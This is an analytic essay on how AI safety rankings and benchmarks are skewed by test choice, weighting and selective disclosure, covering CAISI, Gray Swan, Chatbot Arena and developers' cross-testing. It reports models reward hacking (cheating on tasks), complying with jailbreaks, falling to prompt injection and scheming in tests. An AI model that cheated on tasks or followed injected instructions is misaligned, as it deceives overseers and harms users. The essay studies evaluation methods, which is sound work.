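None of the six tests rewards a model for answering harmless requests. A model that declined everything would do very well on the first two and tell no lies on MASK. The virology test even counts against a model that helps legitimate researchers, because the same answer could help someone else make a weapon. That penalty is reasonable for dangerous knowledge, but a laboratory choosing a research assistant might want the opposite ranking.

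Because the index averages six tests equally, a 30-point improvement on any one test moves it by 5 points. Two of the tests, Machiavelli and TextQuests Harm, measure conduct in fictional settings and together make up a third of the index. If they rank models similarly, the index partly counts the same behaviour twice. The miscalibration test may partly measure capability, since a model that gets more questions right has less room to be overconfident.

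Capability did not decide the result. Gemini 3 Pro led the Center's text and vision rankings when the index appeared but ranked ninth for risk, where Claude Opus 4.5 came first with a score of 33.6. Google and Anthropic have both released newer models since, so these rankings are a poor guide to their current models.

### HELM Safety, AIR-Bench and TrustLLM

University suites tend to cover a wider range of harms, but they also become outdated. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) combined five benchmarks that cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception, and ran 24 models on them. They wanted a standard set because each developer was reporting different tests. They cite earlier research that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. Developers of leading models had used only 12 of these as of March 2024.

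HELM Safety includes discrimination, which Artificial Analysis leaves out, but has no separate category for chemical or biological weapons. One of its five benchmarks, Anthropic Red Team, comes from Anthropic, whose models the suite compares with others. It's unclear whether this would raise or lower Anthropic's scores relative to its rivals'. Anthropic has had more opportunity than they have to train on the test, but attacks written with its models in mind might be better suited to those models' weaknesses.

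AIR-Bench takes its categories from government regulations and company policies, so it comes closer to what a compliance officer means by safety. TrustLLM covers truthfulness, fairness and privacy as well as harmful requests. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) lists TrustLLM among frameworks that are easy to start using but static, with broad domains such as "toxicity". Broad domains can hide differences that matter to a particular buyer.

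HELM Safety, AIR-Bench and TrustLLM all date from 2024. HELM Safety's launch list covers models from the generation of Claude 3, and reweighting the scores can't make it informative about current models. The tests have to be run on each new model, and the published items have had longer to enter its training data than they had for the model before. Old suites can still influence newer comparisons. The Future of Life Institute used results from all three as indicators in its Winter 2025 index, together with benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety.

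Newer academic tests also cover images. In *A Safety Report*, GPT-5.2 gave safe responses 92.14% of the time on tests that combine text and pictures, well ahead of Grok 4.1 Fast and Doubao 1.8. Scores dropped as low as 44% on harmful memes that depend on cultural knowledge. Adding more memes to the suite would lower the average and might change the gaps between models, while a text-only suite such as HELM Safety would not reveal the problem.

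### The US government's tests of Chinese models

CAISI published its first large comparison in 2025, testing three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to CADE, CAISI produced it under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which requires federal evaluation of foreign AI systems.

The largest safety gap was in jailbreaks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that DeepSeek's models complied with harmful requests in 95% to 100% of tests and the American models in 5% to 12%. It also said the models ran on local weights, which seems possible for DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss but not for GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights are not public. Filters might therefore have helped some of the American models, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap because gpt-oss is also an open-weight model. If the 5% to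 12% range includes gpt-oss running without a filter, an open model can refuse about as well as the closed ones did.

Other parts of the comparison depended more on the rater's choices. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones. This is legitimate to measure, but a test built around one government's false claims is bound to be hardest for models trained under that government. A Chinese agency could design a similar test around false claims by the US government.

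CAISI used different American models to compare performance and cost with DeepSeek. It found that the best American model outperformed DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark, and that one American model cost 35% less for similar performance. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* pointed out that the performance lead came largely from one proprietary model, while the cost comparison used a smaller one. A reader could easily conclude that a single American model was both better and cheaper.

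In May 2026 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that covered only capability and explained its choices better. To choose a reference model for comparing cost, CAISI excluded American models that performed much worse on public benchmarks or cost much more per token. That left only GPT-5.4 mini, and DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. V4 appeared to trail American models by about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report and by about eight months on CAISI's.

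Weighting also affected the size of the gap between Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4. In CAISI's published scores, Opus beat DeepSeek on five of the nine benchmarks and lost on four. A plain average of the nine puts Opus ahead by 4.8 points. Averaging within each of the five subject areas first, and then across them, increases its lead to 7.7 points, because three of the four benchmarks DeepSeek won are in mathematics, which then counts as only one area of five. CAISI's own method fits a statistical model instead of averaging, but it also gives the five areas equal weight.

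The assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, followed in July 2026 and returned to safety. Its results were mixed:

- **Agent hijacking.** Public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2, even though CAISI picked the best of 31 for each model. When CAISI used software to search for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open models but not as long as the American closed ones.
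- **Hacking.** GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests. It refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build working exploits without saying that the purpose was malicious.
- **Biology.** GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than the other Chinese models, but many more than the American ones.

A rater could have made GLM-5.2 look very safe by using only public hijacking attacks and openly malicious requests, or made it look as if it had no safeguards by using only exploit-building tasks. Picking the strongest attack separately for each model was a good decision, because a single attack used on every model might target one developer's weak spot. But with only thirty requests, a model that complied with three would have a compliance rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 27%.

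In its safety tests, CAISI, like Artificial Analysis, left the public filters on for the American closed models and ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no filters added. It acknowledges that the developers' own services might have given different results, especially on safety. For the capability tests, CAISI used unfiltered versions of the American models, which the public can't use, so that refusals would not lower their scores. Each setting suits the question it was meant to answer, but the American models' capability and safety scores come from different systems, and both settings help the American side.

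With access to those versions, CAISI could also test every model's refusals without filters, if the developers agreed. Artificial Analysis can't make that comparison, which would show how much of the American lead comes from training.

The American models in the GLM-5.2 safety tests were all closed and the Chinese models all open, so some of the gap between countries may be a gap between closed and open models. Gray Swan's later results support this explanation. Its prompt-injection attacks succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model from the American company Nvidia, and 64.7% of the time against China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

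### The same developers on different indices

Gray Swan launched its tracker in December 2026 with 17 private benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. The tracker lists results separately for each benchmark. Gray Swan developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, but says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings.

The table shows some of its results alongside three other comparisons. Raters have rarely tested the same version of a model, so the table names the model where possible. Lower percentages are better for prompt injection and for reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to get a good score.

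| Developer | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Center for AI Safety, late 2025 | CAISI biology test, July 2026 | Gray Swan, reward hacking | iAfrica and Fakti.bg on Gray Swan, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st | 1st (Opus 4.5) | Top group | 4.1% (Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5) | Close behind Google |
| OpenAI | 2nd | – | Top group | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | – |
| Google DeepMind | 3rd | 9th (Gemini 3 Pro) | – | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 2.3% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
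| Z.ai | 5th | – | Middle (GLM-5.2) | Among the worst | – |
| xAI | 7th | – | – | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | – |
| DeepSeek | 8th | – | Bottom group (V4) | – | – |
| Moonshot | – | – | Bottom group (Kimi K2.6) | Among the worst | 64.7% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Nvidia | – | – | – | Among the worst | 94.3% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) |

Anthropic does well in every comparison, and OpenAI does well in every one that includes it. OpenAI ranks ahead of Anthropic on reward hacking but behind it in the Institute's index because the two comparisons cover different things. Most of the Institute's indicators concern company policy, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* judged the index more useful for assessing vendors' governance than for ranking products. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, also found much stronger safeguards in one Anthropic model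 and one OpenAI model than in one xAI model and one Google model.

Google's position varies most. Its best models lead on prompt injection, but one of its models has the worst reward-hacking figure in the table. This is partly because the tests cover different skills, resisting an attacker and doing a task honestly, but more because of which models were tested. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash are 54.8 points apart on the same test by the same rater, which is more than the 46.8 points between Anthropic and xAI. A rater that tested only one Google model could place the company near the leaders or at the bottom, depending on the model.

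Z.ai comes fifth in the Institute's index and in the middle of CAISI's biology results, but it is among the worst on reward hacking. The missing filters are unlikely to explain this, because filters are meant to block harmful requests and these agents were cheating on ordinary tasks. In addition, the two highest reward-hacking figures belong to closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Grok 4.7 allows the closest thing to a direct comparison between raters. F5 Labs ranks the model's High version third, while Gray Swan found that Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of its runs. Security tests measure whether outsiders can turn a model against its user, so a model that cheats on its own can still pass them.

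Nvidia's partnership with the test makers did not guarantee it a good score. The company helped to write both Gray Swan's new tests and the Artificial Analysis list of risks, but its model came last on prompt injection. Partners could still have influenced which tests exist.

The size of the prompt-injection gap also depends on how many attacks the test allows. Gray Swan reports the share of cases in which an attacker succeeds within 15 attacks. If every attack had the same independent chance of working, Nemotron's 94.3% would correspond to about 17% per attack and Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% to about 0.2%. The gap per attack would then be about 17 points instead of 92.

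Anyone combining Gray Swan's results into a single ranking would have to deal with missing data before choosing weights. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and Gemini 4 Neon has eight, so their simple averages would cover different tests. Averaging only the shared tests would fix that, but the developer with fewer results would then decide which tests count.

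## Selection by developers compared with selection by third parties

Artificial Analysis, CAISI and the Future of Life Institute judge AI developers from outside. Developers also test their own models, usually before anyone else can, and publish some of the results. Developers know more than any outsider about how their models behave, but they also have the most to gain from choosing tests on which their models do well.

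### Who controls which choices

A first-party evaluation is a developer's test of its own model, and a third-party evaluation is a test by anyone else. A developer sees all of its results before deciding which to publish. It also chooses the model version, the settings and the date. In the earlier example of twenty benchmarks, publishing only the best five increased a 2-point lead to 11.7 points. Any rater could select results this way, but a developer preparing a launch may already have all twenty.

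A third party chooses which developers to compare as well as which tests to use, but it needs money and access. Artificial Analysis can't switch off a closed developer's filters, and no outsider can find out what a developer paid its data workers unless the developer discloses it. Third parties also tend to study famous models. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that American models received the most third-party testing, followed by Chinese ones.

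A developer that tests its rivals can choose which competitors to include and can pick tests on which it already knows its own model does well.

The line between first and third parties isn't always clear. Gray Swan, for instance, is a third party, but it built most of its benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it also tests.

### Why customers don't always treat silence as bad news

In separate 1981 papers about sellers who know the quality of their goods, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that selective disclosure should defeat itself. Suppose developers' scores on a safety test are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a developer can publish its true score or say nothing, but can't lie.

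If customers assume that a silent developer is average, with a score of 50, every developer above 50 does better by publishing its score. The silent developers then range from 0 to 50, so customers who realize this assume a score of 25, and the developers between 25 and 50 publish too. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain from publishing, and customers assume that a silent developer has the lowest possible score.

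The argument requires customers to know that the developer ran the test. Another economist, Ronald Dye, analysed what happens when they don't in a 1985 paper. Let *p* be the probability that a developer has run the test. Some silent developers now have nothing to report, so silence looks less bad. Those that did run the test publish only if they score above

100 × (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)) / *p*

Developers that did badly on a test benefit when customers doubt that they ran it. If customers think there is a 50% chance that a developer ran the test, developers with scores below about 41 don't disclose them, and customers treat them as if they had scored 41. The threshold falls to 31 when customers think the chance is 80%, and is still 9 when they think it is 99%.

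Customers also need to know how many tests a developer ran, because they can't correct for selection from the published results alone. If they knew that five published benchmarks were the best of twenty, and how widely the twenty results varied, they could subtract 9.7 points from the 11.7-point lead and recover the true average of 2.

The argument's other conditions are also doubtful for safety tests. Customers may be unable to check that the developer tested the same version that it sells. They may also disagree about what counts as good news, since a high refusal rate that reassures a school may annoy a security researcher. Publishing a bad result can also harm the developer in ways unrelated to customers, for example by attracting regulators' attention or showing attackers where a model is weak.

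Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten representatives of model developers in September 2025, and some of the answers fit this account. One called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. That strategy makes sense only if reporting nothing looks better than reporting a bad number. Another said developers often run an evaluation only when it helps sell the product, affects business metrics or is required by regulation, so a missing result can also mean that the developer never ran the test.

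A third party can make a company's silence more informative by asking every company the same question and publishing which ones refused to answer. The Future of Life Institute does this with its survey, although its reviewers disagreed about how to treat companies that did not answer.

### What developers publish at release

Two large studies have examined what developers choose to report. One, *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), recorded every benchmark in the main announcements of 139 model releases by eleven developers in 2025. Of these announcements, 112 mentioned at least one benchmark, and together they mentioned 231.

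Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 of those appeared in a single release. Readers could therefore use the announcements to compare two or more developers on only the other 85. The most common benchmark, a mathematics test called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements the study analysed, and the fifteenth most common appeared in 16.0%. If developers chose benchmarks independently, two randomly chosen announcements would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time, and both include the fifteenth most common benchmark less than 3% of the time.

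Developers also disagreed about what the same benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but developers presented it as a coding test in only 53.7% of the announcements that used it. In others, they called it a test of reasoning or agent skills, and xAI changed its label from coding to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A developer can therefore choose which results to report and then fit its claims to them.

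Doubts about a benchmark's quality did not seem to discourage developers from using it. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard knowledge test, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the year's mentions of the benchmark came after that report.

This does not prove cherry-picking. A speech model and a coding model need different tests, and 28.1% of the benchmarks came out during 2025, so some developers had little time to adopt them. Baack and colleagues think it unlikely that the published benchmarks reflect everything developers run internally, but they could not see the unpublished results, which are needed to tell whether the published ones are unusually flattering.

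The study also provides little evidence about safety. None of the fifteen most popular benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, but the team left out model cards, the technical documents in which developers often report on safety.

Reuel and colleagues scored 186 first-party release reports, including model cards, on how much detail they gave about seven kinds of social impact: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data workers and content moderators. Scores ranged from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly. They compared these reports with 248 sources published after release, of which 211 were entirely third-party, 17 entirely first-party and 20 a mix.

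First-party reports scored 0.77 on average, and third-party evaluations scored 2.64. In each of the seven areas, the odds of a higher score were at least nine times greater for third parties. (The quarterly averages for the 186 release reports give an overall average of about 0.56, so the 0.77 presumably includes reports that developers published later.)

Part of this gap comes from how the team found its sources. It searched for third-party papers by topic and kept only peer-reviewed ones from that search. A peer-reviewed paper about bias in language models is almost certain to describe a test of bias in detail, while a release report was scored on all seven topics, including any it was not meant to cover. A fairer comparison might score third parties' general reports about a model on all seven topics as well.

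Comparing developers' reports with earlier ones avoids this problem. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. One interviewee from a developer said that bias was something "we downplay" in the current political climate. Developers had shown they could report these things and then stopped, which suggests incentives explain at least part of the change.

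The scores also rank developers quite differently from the Future of Life Institute's index. Google's release reports averaged 1.30, Meta's 1.18, DeepSeek's 0.77, OpenAI's 0.74 and Anthropic's 0.51. If a rater dropped financial costs, environmental costs and labour, OpenAI would pass DeepSeek, by 1.10 to 0.90, but Anthropic would still be last of the five with 0.83. The scores measure how detailed a developer's reporting is, not safety, so a developer that thoroughly described a terrible result would score 3.

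Third parties can't fill all the gaps that developers leave. Only about 8% of first-party reports mentioned the conditions of data workers and moderators, and third parties reported almost nothing on the subject either. A scorecard built from third-party tests would probably leave it out, even if readers cared about it a great deal.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

A developer can also influence what a third party publishes. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests, and one rated 11 points above should win about 52%.

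*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some developers tested many private versions of a model on the Arena before a launch and could choose to publish only one version's score. It counted 27 private models from Meta and ten from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4. Including the Arena's separate image leaderboard would bring Meta's total to 43. The paper found no private models from academic laboratories.

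*The Leaderboard Illusion* had no access to the private models' scores, so it simulates the gain from private testing and doesn't measure how much Meta or Google gained. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing twenty. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the size of the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes.

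The disagreement is mostly about how much scores vary between versions. The best of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 11 points from 50 versions implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions implies a standard deviation of about 27, and a gain of 100 points from 10 versions implies about 65. Chance in the voting would produce a standard deviation of roughly 5 among equally good models, but the larger figures would require real differences between the versions.

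Singh and colleagues also ran a live experiment in which they submitted two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, and identical copies would typically differ by about 12, so the 17-point gap is not unusual. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. That gap is about twice its standard error and is more likely to be real, though it comes from only one pair.

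Arena says that new votes after the release make the bias shrink to zero, but this is true only of the part that comes from luck, just as rerunning five chosen benchmarks removes only the part of a gap that came from noise. Real differences between versions remain. Arena sees that as a benefit because developers learn which of their models people like best, and it is one if readers only want to know which model Arena users prefer. But a developer that picks its highest-rated version may be picking one whose style appeals to voters, and readers who take the rating as a measure of general quality will then overestimate the model.

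The version of a model on a leaderboard may not be the version the developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison writes that the Llama 4 model that did well on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released to the public.

Singh and several other lead researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. They disclosed this and said the study grew out of their experience submitting models. Arena denied giving anyone special treatment. It said any developer could test privately if there was capacity, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI.

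Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score permanently and limiting private tests to perhaps three versions at a time. LMArena, as the organisation was then called, published a policy in September 2025 that does neither. Developers may still test several versions and receive the results privately. The organisation now marks a model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after its release. This addresses scores inflated by luck, but developers can still choose which of the tested versions to release.

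Chatbot Arena doesn't measure safety in the sense most scorecards use, but a safety leaderboard with the same rules would have the same problem. Developers might exploit it more easily, because a slightly more cautious version of a model could score much higher on a test of refusals.

### Safety tests that follow capability

A developer might also choose safety tests on which any highly capable model would do well. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave this name to presenting improvements in general capability as improvements in safety. They proposed a way to find the tests that make it possible:

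1. Collect several models' scores on a range of capability benchmarks and put them on a common scale.
2. Find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most, and use it to give each model one capability score. (For 26 chat models, this combination accounted for about 71% of the variation.)
3. Rank the models by capability and by their scores on a safety benchmark, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

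Two benchmarks commonly used for alignment, or how well a model does what people want, correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.787 for MT-Bench, in which a language model marks conversations, and 0.621 for Chatbot Arena. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.787 means that the more capable of two randomly chosen models would also score higher on MT-Bench about 80% of the time. A developer with a very capable model could therefore expect to do well on MT-Bench even if it had done no work on safety.

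The correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark fails to measure safety. A more capable medical assistant may make fewer dangerous mistakes, which benefits patients even if the improvement isn't called safety research. Ren and colleagues accept that capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, and they warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. They object to counting this kind of progress as separate from capability.

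A developer with a weak model, or a rival of the leading company, would also gain by choosing a benchmark with a negative correlation, where more capable models do worse. The paper showed that developers could exploit these correlations but didn't measure how often they had. The models it tested, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are several generations old, so the correlations may have changed.

### A test that found no clear sign of gaming

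*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looked for signs that developers optimise for certain benchmarks. It used a statistical method that gives each model a single capability estimate from whatever benchmarks are available. The team called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers had ever reported a result on it. They then estimated each model's capability twice, once from nine optimized-for benchmarks and once from ten on which none of the eight had reported results. They used only benchmarks created in 2024 or later so that the two groups would be similarly difficult.

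If developers trained for the reported benchmarks, or reported only those on which their models did well, the first estimate should be higher. It was 0.12 units higher, or about two to three months of progress at the rates in the paper. The team then repeatedly split the benchmarks at random to see how often chance would produce a gap of that size. The *p*-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the difference was not statistically significant.

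This result is evidence that developers' reported scores are not greatly inflated. If developers had gained a year's worth of apparent progress from their choice of benchmarks, the test would very probably have detected it.

The test could easily have missed a smaller effect, though. The paper doesn't include a power calculation, but the average *p*-value is enough for a rough estimate. If chance differences follow a normal distribution, the gap would have needed to be about 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, to be significant. Leading developers are often only a few months apart, so an effect too small for this test to detect could still change their order.

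The definition of "optimized-for" also makes the effect harder to see. A benchmark that only Mistral reported would count as "optimized-for" even when the team estimated the capability of a Claude model. If all developers gained equally from the benchmarks they reported, the gap between "optimized-for" benchmarks and the others would grow while the gaps between developers stayed the same.

The same paper found that developers' models have different strengths. Claude models scored higher on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and lower on a benchmark for recognising places from images. Some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. So Anthropic could gain by reporting programming tests and Google by reporting image tests, even if neither had trained its models for a particular benchmark.

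Google DeepMind funded the study and employed two of its five authors. The other three worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Google DeepMind's involvement is a reason to want an independent replication, which would be easy because the code is public.

The result applies mainly to capability, because almost all of the benchmarks tested mathematics, programming, knowledge or reasoning. Selective reporting could be a bigger problem for safety benchmarks. Customers expect to see certain capability benchmarks and would notice if a developer left them out, but they have no similar list for safety. But developers may have put less effort into gaming safety tests, because they have spent years competing over capability scores.

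### Developers that test their rivals

In the best-known case of developers testing each other's models, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to evaluate one another's and published their results on the same day in August 2025. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half, and OpenAI (2025) described its own under a similar title. Each company used its own in-house tests, so each chose the questions for the other's models.

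Anthropic's tests covered flattery of users, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine human oversight. Anthropic ran them with some of the models' external safeguards switched off, which required OpenAI's cooperation.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly on Anthropic's tests, so those tests did not simply favor Anthropic's models. It also reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, such as making drugs.

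Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reported that Anthropic's Claude models also did very well on OpenAI's tests of instruction hierarchy, which means following higher-priority instructions when a user's request conflicts with them. Reasoning models (those that work through a problem before answering) had both the highest and the lowest rates of scheming.

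As with Google's models on Gray Swan's tests, the result depended heavily on which of the company's models was tested. VentureBeat reported that both companies found their reasoning models resistant to jailbreaks and general chat models such as GPT-4.1 easier to misuse. Timing also mattered, because OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out and began its account by describing GPT-5's improvements.

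The exercise may have been fairer than most tests of rivals because the two companies had agreed to test each other's models. Each knew that the other was about to publish results on its models, so neither had much to gain from an obviously unfair test. A company that tests a competitor without such an agreement has less reason to be fair.

Anthropic has also compared its models with rivals' models using test suites that it wrote and open-sourced. In one of them, Petri, released in October 2025, one language model plays the user and another scores the conversation. In Anthropic's first comparison with Petri, which covered 14 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for first place.

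A second suite, released in November 2025, tests political even-handedness with pairs of requests from opposite sides of an issue. Anthropic wrote the prompts and used a Claude model as the main judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% and Grok 4 scored 96%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 at 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%.

Anthropic's model shared first place in one comparison and came slightly behind two rivals in the other. These results don't clearly favor Anthropic, but it still decided which comparisons to run and publish. Because Anthropic released the software, outsiders can check the scoring by rerunning the same tests with a different judge. They can't use it to find out whether Anthropic tried other suites first.

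Some comparisons don't produce a winner. Anthropic reported that a team led by participants in its fellowship programme generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to choose between conflicting principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them, and so did models from the same company. The scenarios force hard choices, so they probably exaggerate how much the models differ in everyday use.

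### What drug trials show about sponsors

A handful of comparisons can't establish whether developers tend to score best on their own tests. Medicine has much better evidence, because drug companies have often paid for trials that compare their own product with a competitor's.

Heres and colleagues (2006) collected 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with one another. Drug companies had sponsored 33 of them, and in 90% of those the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug. If sponsorship made no difference, a sponsor's drug should win about half of the trials that have a winner. The contradictory results gave the paper its title, *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*.

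The researchers identified ways that bias could arise without anyone faking data, through the doses, the choice of patients, the statistical methods and the reporting of findings. Each has an equivalent in AI testing. Giving a rival's drug at an unsuitable dose is like running a rival's model with unsuitable settings, and choosing patients who suit one drug is like choosing test items that suit one model. Unpublished trials could add to the bias, as unpublished test results could in AI.

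There are good reasons not to apply the 90% figure to AI developers. A drug stays the same for decades, so different sponsors can test the same pair of drugs and contradict each other in public. AI developers replace their models within months, so two companies may never publish tests of the same pair of versions. A contradiction like the one Heres and colleagues found would be harder to notice.

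Cost could also make the bias either stronger or weaker than in drug trials. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, so a company can't run twenty and publish the best five. An AI developer can run twenty benchmarks quite cheaply, which gives it more results to choose from. But outsiders can rerun a public benchmark cheaply too, whereas almost nobody can afford to repeat a rival's clinical trial. A developer that published an unfair comparison on public items would therefore be more likely to be exposed than a drug company was, as long as outsiders could still access the same model versions.

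## How a scorecard can be checked

Rerunning a scorecard's tests can't show whether they belonged in the comparison, so an auditor needs other checks for selection bias. The most powerful ones have to start before anyone has seen a result.

### Before the results are known

The auditor first needs a written claim that is specific enough to show which tests would be fair. "A is safer than B" is too vague. A better claim is "A's main model, as sold to businesses in March, refuses requests for help with fraud, weapons and hacking more often than B's." Benchmarks often give little help in choosing tests. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 72 (34%) specify the risks they don't cover.

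The rater then declares a pool, which is a list of every benchmark that could fairly test the claim, and states the eligibility rule. Anyone can later compare the pool with the suite and see what the rater left out. The pool can also be biased if the eligibility rule happens to exclude tests on which one developer does badly. Letting the developers and their critics nominate benchmarks before the list closes would make this bias less likely.

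If the pool is too big to run in full, the rater needs a rule for choosing from it, and the simplest is a random draw. In the earlier example of twenty benchmarks with an average gap of 2 points, drawing five at random favours neither developer, but B comes out ahead 29% of the time by luck. Drawing separately from each kind of harm reduces the effect of luck. If differences between five equally common kinds of harm account for half of the variance in the gaps, drawing one benchmark from each kind cuts the standard deviation of the average gap from 3.6 points to about 2.5.

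The draw has to be public. A rater who favours B and can secretly redraw has a 64% chance of getting a suite that puts B ahead within three draws, and an 82% chance within five. Announcing in advance that the next national lottery numbers will decide the draw would prevent this.

The plan should also fix the weights. Yu and colleagues suggest basing them on how often people make each kind of request in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of hateful requests and 84.8% of sexual ones, but sexual requests were about 42 times as common. Multiplying how often each kind of request occurs by how often the model complies with it gives about 0.9% of all conversations for sexual requests and 0.007% for hateful ones. (The paper reports 0.12% for sexual requests, which doesn't match its inputs.) Weights like these are hard to manipulate, but they would give almost no weight to a rare request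 for help with a biological weapon, so a rater concerned about catastrophe would have to add a measure of severity.

Registration means putting the whole plan in a dated public record. An auditor can then compare the plan with the published scorecard and ask about every difference. If the register also lists plans that never led to a publication, the auditor can find comparisons that a rater abandoned.

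Registering a plan doesn't stop a rater from using what it already knows, which is a bigger problem for AI than for medicine. Nobody knows the result of a drug trial before it starts, but developers' scores on public benchmarks are often already available. A rater could look up the scores, choose the five benchmarks that suit it and then register that choice. To be convincing, a plan should cover models that are not yet released or test items that nobody has run. CAISI partly did this when it committed to its benchmarks before seeing DeepSeek V4's results, although a public record of the commitment would be easier for outsiders to check.

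### Dropping tests and changing weights

Few scorecards come with a registered plan, so an auditor usually has to start from the published results. Dropping one benchmark at a time needs only the separate scores. If *G* is the composite gap and the dropped benchmark has weight *w* and gap *g*, the new gap is

(*G* − *wg*) / (1 − *w*)

Recomputing the scorecard with one test dropped at a time shows whether the lead depends on a single test. This can miss a bias that two similar tests share, because dropping either one leaves the other in place. The auditor can address this by dropping near-duplicates together. Dropping one company at a time takes just as little work, and is worth doing if the scorecard uses min-max scaling or win rates.

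An auditor can test many weightings at once by drawing the weights at random. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on *FORTRESS* whenever the risk score had more than 28% of the weight and the over-refusal score had the rest, so it would win in 72% of draws if every split were equally likely. But drawing every split with equal probability treats putting 99% of the weight on over-refusal as no less reasonable than weighting the two scores equally. The auditor can restrict the draws to a range that people would defend, but choosing that range also requires judgment.

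A scorecard built from hand-picked benchmarks can pass all of these checks, which is a serious weakness. Suppose the rater in the twenty-benchmark example publishes the five most favourable to A. The expected gaps on them are about 17, 13, 11, 9 and 8 points. Dropping the largest still leaves A ahead by an average of 10.4 points, and A wins under every set of weights because it leads on every test. The scorecard would look very robust, and an auditor who had no list of the other fifteen benchmarks might certify it.

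### Every reasonable specification at once

Changing one choice at a time can also miss the effects of combinations. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends varying the indicators, scaling, weights and other choices together and reporting how far the ranks move. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) turned the same idea into a procedure called specification-curve analysis. The analyst lists all the reasonable ways of doing the calculation, runs each one, and shows the results in order of size. The analyst then tests whether the results as a whole could have come from chance.

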